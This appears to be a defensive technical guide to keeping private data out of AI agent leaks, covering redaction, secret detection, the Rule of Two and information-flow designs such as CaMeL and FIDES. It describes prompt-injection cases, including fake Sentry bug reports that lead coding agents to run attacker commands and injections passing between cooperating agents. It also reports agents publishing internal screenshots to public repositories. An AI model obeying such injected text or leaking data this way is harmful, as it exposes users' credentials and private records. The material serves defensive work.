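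Approving text with an emoji is quick, but a maintainer may add a heart to thank someone without checking the text for instructions to an agent. A dedicated tag is safer, and the company should remove it whenever someone edits the text. GitHub Next also warns that an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can write text that counts as approved. Its system tracks which data came from private repositories but doesn't yet stop that data from reaching the wrong place, so a high trust label there does not protect against a leak.

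### The Microsoft 365 Copilot fault

This work would be unnecessary if platforms labelled content themselves and enforced the labels reliably. Microsoft 365 comes closer to this than most platforms. A company can apply sensitivity labels to emails and files, then write a data loss prevention (DLP) policy that keeps Copilot from processing items with a particular label.

That combination failed in January 2026, when Copilot Chat summarised emails that customers had labelled confidential, although a policy to block this was active. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026) dates the discovery to January 21 and reports that Microsoft began to roll out a fix in early February. According to the advisory quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot*, a code fault let Copilot pick up items from the Sent Items and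 Drafts folders. Inboxes were unaffected, though TechRadar presumes that threads in those two folders also included incoming messages.

Microsoft replied that the fault gave nobody access to information "they weren't already authorized to see". Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies* carries a fuller statement, in which the company added that its access controls and data protection policies "remained intact". Microsoft acknowledged that Copilot should have excluded the protected emails, and said it had deployed an update to enterprise customers worldwide.

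The reply answers one worry, since there is no sign that one employee could read another's drafts through Copilot. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot AI Bug Exposes Confidential Emails by Bypassing Security Controls* refers to "privacy breaches", but that summary is AI-generated and describes no victim. The reply doesn't resolve the whole problem, though, because the customers had set up the policy to keep certain emails away from the AI even when the user was allowed to read them. Once a confidential draft is in an assistant's context, the user may paste the assistant's summary of it into a message to someone else.

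The labels in this case were correct and the policy was switched on, but the software that should have applied them failed, so better labelling would not have helped. A customer who had tested the policy with one labelled email in the inbox would have seen it work. A useful test needs a labelled item in every folder and file store that the assistant can search, and the company has to repeat the test after updates.

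Even when the software works as intended, the policy covers only emails sent on or after January 1, 2025, and excludes calendar invitations, according to Microsoft's documentation. An earlier email about a lawsuit or an invitation to a meeting about redundancies can therefore reach Copilot even with the right label.

According to the documentation, the policy also covers only files in SharePoint Online and OneDrive for Business, but Microsoft has been extending it to other storage locations. *Microsoft Extends DLP Policy for Copilot Protection to All Storage Locations* explains that the older method used a file's web address to look up its label, which didn't work for Office files stored elsewhere. The newer method gets the label from the Office application that has the file open.

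A 2025 preview version of the Microsoft documentation described two more limits, which may have changed since. If an email had no matching label but its attachment did, the policy didn't block the attachment. A change to the policy could also take up to four hours to reach Copilot, so a leak could continue for that long after an administrator changed the policy to stop it.

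## Finding and redacting secrets and personal data

Copilot's policy applies to whole emails and files. To hide a single value and leave the rest readable, a company needs redaction, which means removing a sensitive value from text or replacing it with a placeholder. Software has to find sensitive values before it can redact them, and it will miss some.

### Four places to redact

An application can inspect text at four points on its way through an agent.

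| Point | What redaction there can catch | What it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|
| Tool results, before the model reads them | Secrets and personal data from any connector, file or script | Anything the user types into the conversation |
| Arguments, before a tool runs | Details the tool doesn't need, wherever they came from | Misuse of details the tool does need |
| Messages between agents | Case details that one agent passes to another without need | Data that leaves through either agent's tools |
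| The final answer | Values about to reach the reader | Anything that has already left in a tool call |

Redacting tool results is most effective because a model can't repeat a value it never received. It also covers passwords that scripts print. But the agent needs some private details to do its work, so redaction at later points still matters.

The arguments in an agent's tool calls often include more information than the tool needs. *ToolMinimize* (Li and Xu, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks about the weather near their oncologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer centre. The agent sends the weather service the centre's full name and address. The service needed only the city, and its operator can now guess that the user has cancer. Li and Xu gave three models 20 everyday requests like this, and 81% to 88% of the tool calls included at least one unnecessary private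 detail. Explicit privacy instructions lowered the rate to 36% for GPT-4o and 50% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only to 76% for Llama 3.3.

Li and Xu's program compares each argument in a tool call with the tool's description of its inputs. It then deletes, generalizes or shortens unnecessary detail, or replaces it with a dummy value. On 307 live calls, this cut Li and Xu's privacy exposure score by 81% to 92%, and the calls remained valid. The score counts only details that the program detects, so the real reduction may be smaller. The program's standard patterns found only 43.5% of direct identifiers, such as email addresses and phone numbers.

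### What a check of the final answer misses

Many companies check only what the agent tells the user. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured what such a check misses when agents work together. Its 1,000 scenarios covered healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario had 29 private fields, and the task needed three of them. Sharing any other field counted as a leak, even between two agents in the same company.

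Five models worked through the scenarios, first as a single agent and then as a pair, with a coordinator delegating work to a second agent. The researchers dropped 21 failed runs, leaving 4,979.

| Where private data appeared | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Final answer, single agent | 43.2% |
| Final answer, two agents | 27.2% |
| Messages between the two agents | 68.8% |
| The two agents' shared memory | 46.7% |
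| Any of these places, two agents | 68.9% |

In 41.7% of runs, the messages or memory contained private data but the final answer did not. Checking only the final answer would have missed about 61% of the runs that leaked somewhere. The paper says such a check misses 41.7% of violations, but that figure is a share of all runs.

The leaks happened mainly because agents passed on the whole case when they delegated part of it, not because of attackers. Messages between agents leaked data in 69.3% of runs without an attack and 66.3% of runs with a strong one. Whether this does harm depends on who can read the messages, and a company that trusts both agents and protects their records may accept some of these leaks.

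The researchers tested only pairs of agents and used models from 2024, but newer models still have the problem. LeadDev's *Frontier AI models haemorrhage sensitive data* (2026) reports violation rates of up to 51% for frontier models working as enterprise agents.

In a separate test without attacks, a filter on the final answer cut leaks in that answer from 48% to 1% but left leaks in messages and memory at 31%. El Yagoubi and colleagues then built a prototype that also redacted messages and memory. In 120 scenarios, it lowered internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, while task success fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. The prototype had a list of the private fields in each scenario. A company without such a list has to rely on detecting private data and will probably do worse.

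### Prefixes and checksums

Many issuers begin their keys with a fixed prefix. Some GitHub tokens start with `ghp_`, for example, so a detector can search for that prefix followed by the right number of letters and digits. This search is fast and produces few false alarms, but it finds only formats that someone has written a rule for. Even then, a rule can miss a key because of the character that follows it. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (2026) varied only that character, using sixteen that are common in real code. Gitleaks, a widely used open-source scanner, missed the key for eight of the sixteen.

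A checksum is a digit or two that the issuer calculates from the rest of a number. Payment cards, international bank account numbers and British health service numbers all have one. A random number has a one in ten chance of passing the card check, so the check removes about 90% of false matches, but it also rejects a real card number with one mistyped digit. Other identifiers, such as US social security numbers, have no checksum to rule out lookalikes. El Yagoubi and colleagues give the example of a ticket number, TIC-987-65-4321.

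### Why a harmless identifier looks like a key

For keys without a known format, scanners often measure how random a string looks. The usual measure is Shannon entropy,

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the share of the string that each different character makes up. A string that repeats a few characters scores low, and one in which every character is different scores high.

| String | What it is | *H* |
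|---|---|---|
| `aaaaaa111111` | Filler text | 1.00 |
| `mcjrx4` | A real password | 2.58 |
| `7f3a9c1e5b2d8046` | An invented order number | 4.00 |

Gitleaks uses an entropy cutoff of 3.5 bits per character for secrets with no particular format. A scanner using only that cutoff would flag an order number of sixteen different characters, which scores 4.00, and miss a password that scores below 3.5. A key made of the same characters as the order number would also score 4.00, since the characters alone don't show whether a service would accept the string.

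People and models can disagree about what counts as a secret because some public identifiers look like credentials. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026), a study of credentials in the code of 113 companies' web applications, had to exclude Azure identifiers that look like credentials but are public by design. GPT-5.5 classified only 207 of 247 candidates as secrets after another language model had flagged them all.

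Zachary Rice, who created Gitleaks, proposes a different measure in *Rare Not Random*. The tokenizers that prepare text for language models break ordinary words into a few long pieces and unfamiliar strings into many short ones. Rice divides a string's length by its number of pieces and treats any score below 2.5 as a possible secret. "Hello World" scores 3.7, and a made-up GitHub token scores 1.1. The test catches `mcjrx4`, which scores 1.5, but misses "password123" because it is close to ordinary language. The test would probably still flag the order number.

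### Asking the issuer

A scanner can settle some doubtful cases by sending the suspected credential to the service that would have issued it. Rice's newer scanner, Betterleaks, does this to check whether a credential still works, according to AppSec Santa, a site that covers security tools.

If the service accepts a candidate key, the scanner has certainly found a secret. If the service refuses it, the key may still be real, because it may belong to a different service or work only from certain network addresses, as the support agent's payment key should. Each check also takes time and sends the key over the network, so the application should redact first and then use validation to decide which findings a person needs to see urgently.

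### Names and other data without a format

A customer's name has no prefix or checksum for a pattern to match. Named-entity recognition can find it using a model trained to mark people, places and organisations based on the surrounding words. Language-model classifiers also use the surrounding words, but cover more kinds of data.

OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a recent example, is small enough to run on a laptop. It sorts pieces of text into eight categories, including names, addresses, account numbers and secrets. In *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) show that its performance depends heavily on context. It found 91.9% of phone numbers when preceding text identified them, but 31.8% when they appeared alone. For secrets, the figures were 70.8% and 36.1%. Databases often return values without labels, so the application should give the classifier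 each field's name along with its contents.

A general-purpose language model can also judge whether a passage reveals a private fact that has been reworded. On AgentLeak's test set, exact markers and patterns together found 18% of leaks. Adding a language model raised this to 93.4%, with false alarms on 4.8% of harmless passages. The model is slower and more expensive than a pattern, and the company has to run it somewhere that is allowed to receive the unredacted text.

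### How accurate the detectors are

Precision is the share of a detector's alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of sensitive values it finds. The results below include *IssueGuard* (2026), which trained a small model to find secrets in GitHub issues and compared it with TruffleHog, another common scanner. CredData is a public collection of code with labelled credentials.

| Detector | Tested on | Precision | Recall | Source |
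|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy above 3.5 | Possible secrets from CredData | 21.1% | 70.4% | *Rare Not Random* |
| Length per tokenizer piece | Possible secrets from CredData | 57.3% | 98.6% | *Rare Not Random* |
| TruffleHog | Secrets in issue reports | 55.4% | 93.9% | *IssueGuard* |
| IssueGuard | Secrets in issue reports | 92.5% | 92.9% | *IssueGuard* |
| Privacy Filter | Secrets in CredData | 74.7% | 96.5% | de Bourcy and colleagues |
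| Privacy Filter | Personal data in a synthetic collection | 94.0% | 98.0% | de Bourcy and colleagues |
| Privacy Filter | Personal data in synthetic legal and medical questions | 41.4% | 79.5% | de Bourcy and colleagues |

In each case, the people who built the winning detector also ran the test. The rows are also not strictly comparable, because some are based on counts of whole strings and others on counts of pieces of text.

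The last row shows how far accuracy can fall on unfamiliar material. Accuracy fell partly because that collection, unlike the filter, counts only the questioner's own details as personal data. Training the filter on 10% of the collection's training examples raised both figures to about 96%. A company should therefore test a detector on its own tickets and label enough of them to retrain it if necessary.

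A redaction tool can find most sensitive values and still leave at least one visible in most documents. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, tested five existing tools on synthetic contracts, letters and medical summaries. The best tool for British documents found 95.4% of identifiers and 88.9% of names, addresses and organisations, but it left at least one whole value visible in 58.3% of documents. Each document contained about 26 sensitive values, so even a tool that found 98% of them would miss at least one in about 41% of documents (1 − 0.98²⁶), assuming independent misses.

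Beskorovainyi's own program left a whole value visible in only 0.2% of the British documents. It combines two detectors, verifies checksums and, once it has found a name, hides every other mention of it. He developed the program on documents from the same generator as the test documents, so it will probably do worse on real tickets.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose the support agent's tools return 1,000,000 results, 1,000 of which contain a secret. The detector has 95% recall and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless results.

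| | Contains a secret | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 alarms (8.7%) are correct. Checking them all at one minute each would take staff about 182 hours, and 50 secrets would still get through. Most alarms are false even though the detector isn't especially bad, because harmless results outnumber secrets by 999 to 1, and a small error rate on them produces far more alarms than the secrets do.

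Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.1% would cut the false alarms to 999 and make about half of all alarms correct. Raising recall to 99% instead would find 40 more secrets but would not change the number of false alarms. Precision from a benchmark can also mislead when secrets are more common in the benchmark than in the data being scanned. In Rice's test of Betterleaks on CredData, about 22% of the labelled strings were real secrets, compared with 0.1% of the results here.

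The company can automatically redact everything the detector flags and ask people to review only the stronger cases, such as a key that the issuer has confirmed. It can also look for rules that cause an unusual number of false alarms. *Argus* (2025) found that most of TruffleHog's false alarms came from a few rules.

### Deletion, masking and placeholders

When redaction is automatic, the 9,990 false alarms take no staff time, but each one may hide something the agent needs. For example, if the detector mistakes a code version's identifier for a key, the agent can't tell an engineer which version caused a fault. How much this matters depends on what the application puts in place of the redacted value.

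Deleting a value works for a password that the agent never needs, but deleting other values can cause errors. If a customer's phone number is deleted, the model may treat it as missing and prompt the customer for it again. Masking hides part of a value, as when a receipt shows only the last four digits of a card number. The customer can recognise the card, but the model can't use the masked number in a tool call, and two cards may end in the same digits.

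A consistent placeholder replaces a value with the same marker, such as `[CUSTOMER_1]`, every time it appears, so the model can match the customer in the ticket to the one in the payment record. A trusted component keeps the list of real values and restores them when needed, as the credential broker does with keys.

*SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) compared several replacements using four models and 200 tasks, such as choosing the right file.

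| What the model saw | Tasks completed, depending on the model |
|---|---|
| The original text | 93.5% to 100% |
| A generic label for each value | 2.5% |
| A placeholder showing the type of value | 20.5% to 38.5% |
| SlotGuard's replacements | 89.5% to 100% |

SlotGuard keeps the parts of a value that the model uses. A file path keeps its extension, so the model can still identify a PDF, and a key is replaced with a fake one in the same format. These invented tasks depended heavily on file paths, so ordinary placeholders would probably hurt the support agent's performance less. The company should still test redaction on its usual tasks before relying on it.

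Restoring the values can go wrong too. In Beskorovainyi's test, two models wrote 760 summaries and letters from redacted British documents, and his program restored all but one placeholder. In Russian, where names change form with grammar, it restored about 95% of name placeholders. One of the models also invented 21 placeholders in its English answers, and these had no original values to restore. The application should therefore hold back any message that contains an unknown placeholder.

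### A refund with placeholders

Suppose a customer named Ana Ruiz asks for a $40 refund. Before the model reads her ticket, the trusted component replaces her details and records where it is allowed to restore each one.

| Placeholder | Real value | Where the component may restore it |
|---|---|---|
| `[CUSTOMER_1]` | Ana Ruiz | Replies on her ticket |
| `[EMAIL_1]` | Her email address | The address line of those replies |
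| `[PAYMENT_1]` | Her payment number | Calls to the payment service |
| `[CARD_1]` | Her card number, which arrives in step 2 | Nowhere |

1. The model reads that `[CUSTOMER_1]` wants $40 back for `[PAYMENT_1]`. The amount stays visible because the model has to compare it with the payment record.
2. The model asks to look up `[PAYMENT_1]`. The component inserts the real number and sends the call. When the record comes back, the component replaces the card number with `[CARD_1]` before the model reads it.
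3. The model requests a $40 refund of `[PAYMENT_1]`. The component checks that this placeholder belongs to the current ticket, and a person who can see the real details approves the refund.
4. The component restores the payment number, and the credential broker adds the key.
5. The model writes a reply to `[CUSTOMER_1]`. The component inserts Ana's name and sends it to her.

If an injected instruction in the ticket told the agent to post the customer's details in a shared chat channel, the post would contain only `[CUSTOMER_1]` and `[EMAIL_1]`. The agent could still reveal anything in the complaint that the detector had missed, such as an illness, and it could still request a refund that nobody wanted. The component's list also contains private data, so the company should encrypt it and delete it when the ticket closes.

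### Data that escapes detection

Patterns match specific characters, so they can miss the same information in another form. For example, a program may encode a key in base64, a common way to represent data as text. Betterleaks decodes several such formats before it searches. Detectors can also miss ordinary variations in how values are written. Privacy Filter's recall was 63.1% on values with unusual spacing and 67.4% on values with digits written as words.

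A key can also arrive in pieces, with half in one tool result and half in the next. Xia and Park planted 852 credentials in 200 simulated sessions. Typed placeholders left 200 of them (23.5%) recoverable, and these were the credentials that had been split. SlotGuard tracks related fragments throughout a session, and no planted credential leaked when it was used. But it links fragments by keywords and patterns, so it may miss less obvious connections.

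Leaks are harder to catch when the agent paraphrases. El Yagoubi and colleagues classified 226 leaks and found that the agent had reworded the information in 184 of them. For example, it might write that a patient was receiving treatment for diabetes where the record had a diagnostic code. A search for the code would miss that sentence. Removing the diagnosis before the model reads the record works better than trying to recognise every way of expressing it.

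Detectors that scan text can miss images entirely. *PixelLeak*, a September 2026 report by the security company Glow, describes more than 13,000 internal images that coding agents had published on GitHub while working for developers at over 300 organisations. The developers had asked the agents to attach screenshots so that colleagues could review visual changes. GitHub's image upload works in a browser, but the agents were using text commands, so they put the images in public repositories, where the reviewers and anyone else could see them.

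One set of screenshots showed a utility company's billing records. At a software vendor, over a dozen agents adopted the workaround as a skill and uploaded more than a thousand images and recordings, some of which showed features weeks or months before release. Nobody had attacked these agents. When Glow reproduced the problem with Claude Code, the agent reasoned that a public repository was the only way to let reviewers see the images while keeping extra files out of the project.

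In 93% of cases, the images were in an employee's personal account, which a scan of the company's own repositories would not cover. Scanning those accounts for text would not have helped much either, because scanners "read text, not pixels", as Glow puts it. Text scanners also can't read the screenshots that some agents use to operate a computer. *ScreenLeak* (Beaumont, 2026) describes these screenshots as full of names, email addresses and API keys.

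A company can run text recognition on an image and pass the text to its usual detectors. That would probably catch an email address on a billing screen, but a screenshot of an unreleased feature contains no particular string to search for. The application can handle both cases by giving each screenshot the label of the system it shows, so a screenshot of an internal billing screen is labeled Restricted before any software scans it.

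## Blocking flows from private data to outside recipients

Private data stays in the agent's context whenever the task needs it or the detector misses it, so the company also has to control what the agent may do after reading it. The simplest rule is that once the agent has read both untrusted content and private data in a session, the application must, for the rest of that session, block every tool that could send information out or ask a person before running it.

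### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) makes this a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three shouldn't act without approval from a person or some other reliable check. Meta credits Willison's lethal trifecta as an inspiration, but C is broader than his third condition because it includes actions such as refunds and deletions, which may not send any data out.

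An agent can move from one pair of capabilities to another during a session. In Meta's example, the agent browses the internet without access to private data, then loses its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. An instruction it picked up while browsing is still in its context, but the agent can't follow it to send private data out. The application must not turn the outbound tools back on later in that session.

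Applied to the support agent, the rule gives these results:

| Task | A: outside text | B: private data | C: sends or changes something | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell an employee whether a refund went through | Customer's payment note | Payment record | No | Runs |
| Answer a public issue from public documentation | The issue | None | Public comment | Runs |
| Post yesterday's refund total to the finance channel | None, if the tool returns only amounts | Payment totals | Internal post | Runs |
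| Tell a customer where an order is | The ticket | Order history | Reply | Stops |
| Refund a double charge | The ticket | Payment record | Refund | Stops |
| Report a fault from a ticket to the engineers | The ticket | The ticket | New private issue | Stops |

The company wanted the agent mostly for the three tasks it can no longer do. A support ticket contains private data and is written by an outsider, so a session that starts with a ticket already has A and B. The agent can still draft replies for a person to send, which may work for a company that gets twenty tickets a day but not for one that gets two thousand.

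Evoke Security (2025) objects that asking for human confirmation "shifts the burden to the user, which we know fails". This is a fair criticism of the approval option, and Meta itself warns that users may confirm a warning blindly. The objection doesn't apply when a company blocks the call outright.

Meta's diagram, reproduced in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), marks every pair of properties "Safe", which is too generous. An agent with A and C could still post spam or false service notices under the company's name. Meta's text, however, limits the rule to the most serious consequences of prompt injection and lists spam, agent mistakes and excessive privileges among the remaining problems.

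### Separating the plan from the data

A session rule treats every outgoing message alike, including a reply that tells a customer only about her own order. Information-flow control is more precise because it labels individual values, carries the labels along as the agent uses those values, and checks them before each tool call.

The two best-known designs, Google DeepMind's CaMeL and Microsoft's FIDES, appeared in 2025 and build on Willison's "dual LLM" pattern. In this pattern, one model plans the work and requests tools without reading untrusted text. A second, quarantined model reads that text but has no tools, so a hidden instruction can distort its answer but can't make it send anything.

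In CaMeL, the planning model writes a short Python program from the user's request and the tool descriptions before any tool has run. A special interpreter then runs the program and stores each tool result in a variable that the planner never reads (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*). It also records where each value came from. Untrusted data can decide which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a new step.

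The planner therefore has to write code for results it hasn't seen. Connectors need to document the exact format of their output, and many don't.

FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), plans one step at a time. It hides a tool result in a variable only if showing the result would make the label on the planner's context stricter. The planner can pass the variable to another tool unread, have the quarantined model process it, or open it. If the planner opens it, the context takes on the stricter label, which limits what the planner may do next.

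The planner can also restrict the form of the quarantined model's answer. For example, it needs only a yes or no to decide whether a ticket asks for a refund. A policy can let the planner act on that answer because one bit cannot contain an injected instruction, although an attacker can still make the answer wrong.

### How the policy checks a call

FIDES uses two basic checks. The trusted-action check passes if the planner chose the call, and any arguments that matter, using only trusted text. The permitted-flow check passes if every recipient is allowed to read the data. For data *d* going to a set of recipients *R*, this means

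*R* ⊆ readers(*d*).

Suppose an employee types, "Send Ana Ruiz a summary of her recent charges." The label on the payment record allows Ana, support and finance to read the record. It also marks the record as untrusted because it contains notes written by customers.

| Step | What the planner sees | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up Ana's payments | The name of a variable, `charges` | Allowed, because it only reads |
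| 2. Have the quarantined model summarise `charges` | The name of a second variable, `summary`, with the same label | Allowed |
| 3. Send `summary` to Ana | Confirmation that the message went out | Allowed |

Step 3 passes both checks. The employee chose the action and the recipient, and Ana may read her own payment record. The text of the summary is untrusted, but it did not affect the choice of recipient.

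Now suppose the employee asks the agent to deal with whatever Ana's payment notes mention. The planner opens `charges` to read the notes, which makes the planner's context untrusted. One note contains an injected instruction to post the record in a channel shared with a partner company. The model follows the instruction and requests the post.

The call fails the trusted-action check because the planner chose it after reading untrusted text, and it fails the permitted-flow check because the partner's staff aren't permitted readers. The application blocks the call and notifies the planner, which can continue with the rest of the task.

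*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) requires only one of the two checks to pass for tools that send data out. This lets a user deliberately share private data with someone new, provided no outsider's text influenced the request. Like Microsoft's sample rule for Teams channels, this does too little to prevent accidental sharing, so the company should require both checks for customer records and have a person decide the exceptions.

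### What these checks leave open

The quarantined model can still produce a false or empty summary, and the agent will send it to Ana. For cases where that matters, Costa and colleagues suggest a stricter policy that also requires the message text to be trusted.

FIDES also doesn't stop an agent from leaking private data through its choice of action. If the agent books a call for customers with a medical complaint and sends everyone else a form, anyone who sees the booking can infer the complaint. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that this gap is deliberate. Closing it would rule out nearly every visible action once the agent had read something private.

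Both designs assume that the tools and their descriptions are honest. A connector whose description contains a request for the whole conversation is outside their threat model, so the company still has to vet connectors. For the checks to work, someone must also assign correct labels, and the application must be able to identify who will receive each message.

### What the 2025 tests found

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with planted injections. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. Removing the tools a task didn't need cut this to 20. With the checks on, no attacks succeeded against FIDES. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successes, but the researchers examined them and found no breach of the policy.

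The checks reduced the number of tasks the agent could finish. The middle column below shows an agent whose whole context has a single label, which works much like a session rule.

| Tasks completed without an attack | No checks | One label for the session | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
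| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovered part of the loss in every area except travel. Many travel tools are allowed to run after the agent has read untrusted text, so the single label caused little loss there, and GPT-4o often mishandled FIDES's variables. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

A better model can't complete all the lost tasks. Many banking tasks tell the agent to open a file and follow its instructions, which FIDES blocks because it treats the file's author as untrusted. The support agent has the same problem when it reads a ticket to decide whether to make a refund.

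### Successors in 2026

A refused call can go to a person instead of ending the task, so Kolluri and colleagues argue that researchers should count how often the agent has to ask. Their system, PRUDENTIA, adds planning to FIDES. The planner knows the policies in advance and has to justify opening a variable before it does so. These are the AgentDojo results with the o3-mini model:

| Agent | Approvals needed across completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approval |
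|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| One label for the session | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| PRUDENTIA | About 17 | 59.1% |

With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 against 36.8) and completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). In a separate test of browser agents, attacks diverted an ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and website. No attack diverted PRUDENTIA, which completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent. The tasks suited PRUDENTIA because the agent only had to upvote or comment on a post and never needed to read what strangers had written.

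PRUDENTIA can also ask a person to endorse a piece of text, which makes it trusted. If a harmless email lists ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. But if the person overlooks an injected instruction, all the later calls go through too. Endorsement would be a poor choice for customers' tickets, because strangers write them and they may be long.

Shell commands are harder to check because a single command can start other programs, and nobody can reliably predict what they will read or send. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft-led design, therefore monitors the command as it runs. When the command reads a file, FLOWSH adds that file's label to the session. It checks network requests before they leave and holds back file changes until they pass the policy or a person approves them. Labels stay with saved files, so a secret copied into a new file is still treated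 as secret in later sessions.

Kim and colleagues compared FLOWSH with a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee that an action was safe. FLOWSH needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task on office-style work and 22.5 times fewer on Terminal-Bench, a collection of command-line tasks. Its completion rates were 7.9 and 9.7 percentage points lower, respectively. No attack succeeded when FLOWSH ran without human approval, even when the attacker fully controlled the model's output. The samples were small, with 17 office-style tasks and 19 attacks.

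### Splitting the work between agents

A company without any of these systems can still divide a job between agents with different access. One agent could read tickets and customer records but have no outbound tools, while another could post messages but have no access to private data. Neither agent alone has all three properties of the Rule of Two, but together they do if the first can write freely to the second.

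Peters-Gill and colleagues show how an injected instruction crosses that gap, even when CaMeL protects each agent separately. They set up a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent, all running on GPT-5.2, and asked the coordinator to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing job applicants. The database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

The first two agents kept the database text in variables, and their plans didn't change. The coordinator then put the summary into its message to the notification agent. That agent treated the coordinator as its user, so its planner read the stranger's text as part of a trusted request and added a step that emailed the data to an outside recipient.

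The researchers' fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each message into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects an instruction that depends on any tool result, and the receiving planner never sees the contents of the variables. Across five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded on average in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. The researchers had turned off CaMeL's data policies, so these figures measure only whether an attacker could change the plan.

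On a second benchmark, protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the total drop was about 14 points.

Those two models also had the least to gain from CaMeL on this test. Without it, no attack succeeded against GPT-5.5, and only 1.5% succeeded against Fable 5. The argument for accepting the loss therefore depends on attackers who adapt. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large study in which such attackers had some success against every frontier model tested.

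The support company can get part of the benefit with a fixed form. The reading agent chooses one of a few request types and enters a ticket number, and ordinary software looks up the recipient from the ticket. The form has no free-text field, so a stranger's sentence can't pass through it. This works for "order delayed" or "refund made" but not for a customer with an unusual problem.

### Instructions planted in Sentry records

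Many applications report their crashes to Sentry, an error-tracking service. A website sends its reports using a public key in the page's code, so anyone who looks up the key can submit a report. Developers connect coding agents to Sentry through MCP and ask them to fix the reported errors.

Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (June 2026) describes how the security startup submitted false bug reports, each with a "Resolution" section that looked like Sentry's own advice and contained an instruction to run a command. When a developer asked an AI coding agent to look into the error, the agent ran the command with the developer's permissions, which could expose cloud keys, GitHub tokens and the addresses of private repositories.

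Tenet found 2,388 exposed organisations and saw more than 100 agents act on its reports in controlled tests. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* gives an 85% success rate and lists Claude Code, Cursor and Codex among the agents affected.

The company had approved the connector, which returned exactly what Sentry had stored. That approval covered the software but not the text, which came from a stranger. The developer's credentials were also valid, but as OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) points out, a valid credential doesn't establish which actions someone has authorised.

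Tenet also told the agents in their system prompts to treat tool output as untrusted, but they still ran the code. Barak Sternberg, who led the research, told TechSpective (2026) that the agent mistakes the false fix for the conclusion of its own investigation, so it never applies the warning about outside data. This is his interpretation, but the failed test is reason enough not to rely on such a prompt.

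Tenet told Sentry about the problem on June 3. According to The Next Web, Sentry acknowledged it but declined to fix the underlying cause, calling it "technically not defensible", and added a filter for one string. An attacker can get past that filter by changing the wording. Sentry has a point, because a service that accepts crash reports from any visitor's browser can't tell which crashes are real. But its connector could mark the fields that outsiders can write, and an application that checks labels could then refuse to run a command based on those fields.

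In a follow-up that SecurityWeek reported in August, Sentry's own AI agent, Seer, read a crafted report and adopted the false fix as its own recommendation. The coding agent trusted Seer and ran the attacker's code. As in the job-applicant test, an agent trusted a stranger's text more when it came from another agent.

If the example company connects Sentry, it should label error reports and anything Seer writes about them as Outside. The agent can then explain an error and propose a fix, but it needs a person's approval to install a package that the report names. The agent should also run in an environment without production keys, in case the person approves the wrong package.

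### Human approval

People are poor at catching a dangerous request among many harmless ones. Kim and colleagues report that Anthropic found users approve about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts and pay less attention as the prompts accumulate. Most of these requests probably deserve approval, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness.

A later, more direct Anthropic study, described by Willison, replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command partway through the sessions of 1,053 paid testers. Only 13.6% refused it. Paid testers may care less about the computer they are using than employees would, but the refusal rate is low enough that a company shouldn't count a click on "Allow" as strong protection.

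Part of the trouble is what the prompt shows. A person who sees only a command or a tool's name has to work out the consequences alone. A useful prompt states the data, the recipient and the effect. For the post to the partner channel, it might read:

| Field | What the approver sees |
|---|---|
| Data | Ana Ruiz's payment record: two charges of $40 and her notes |
| Recipient | The partner channel: 14 members, 9 of them outside the company |
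| Effect | All 14 can read the record, and deleting the post won't undo that |
| Reason for asking | The 9 outside members may not read this record, and the agent chose this action after reading a customer's note |

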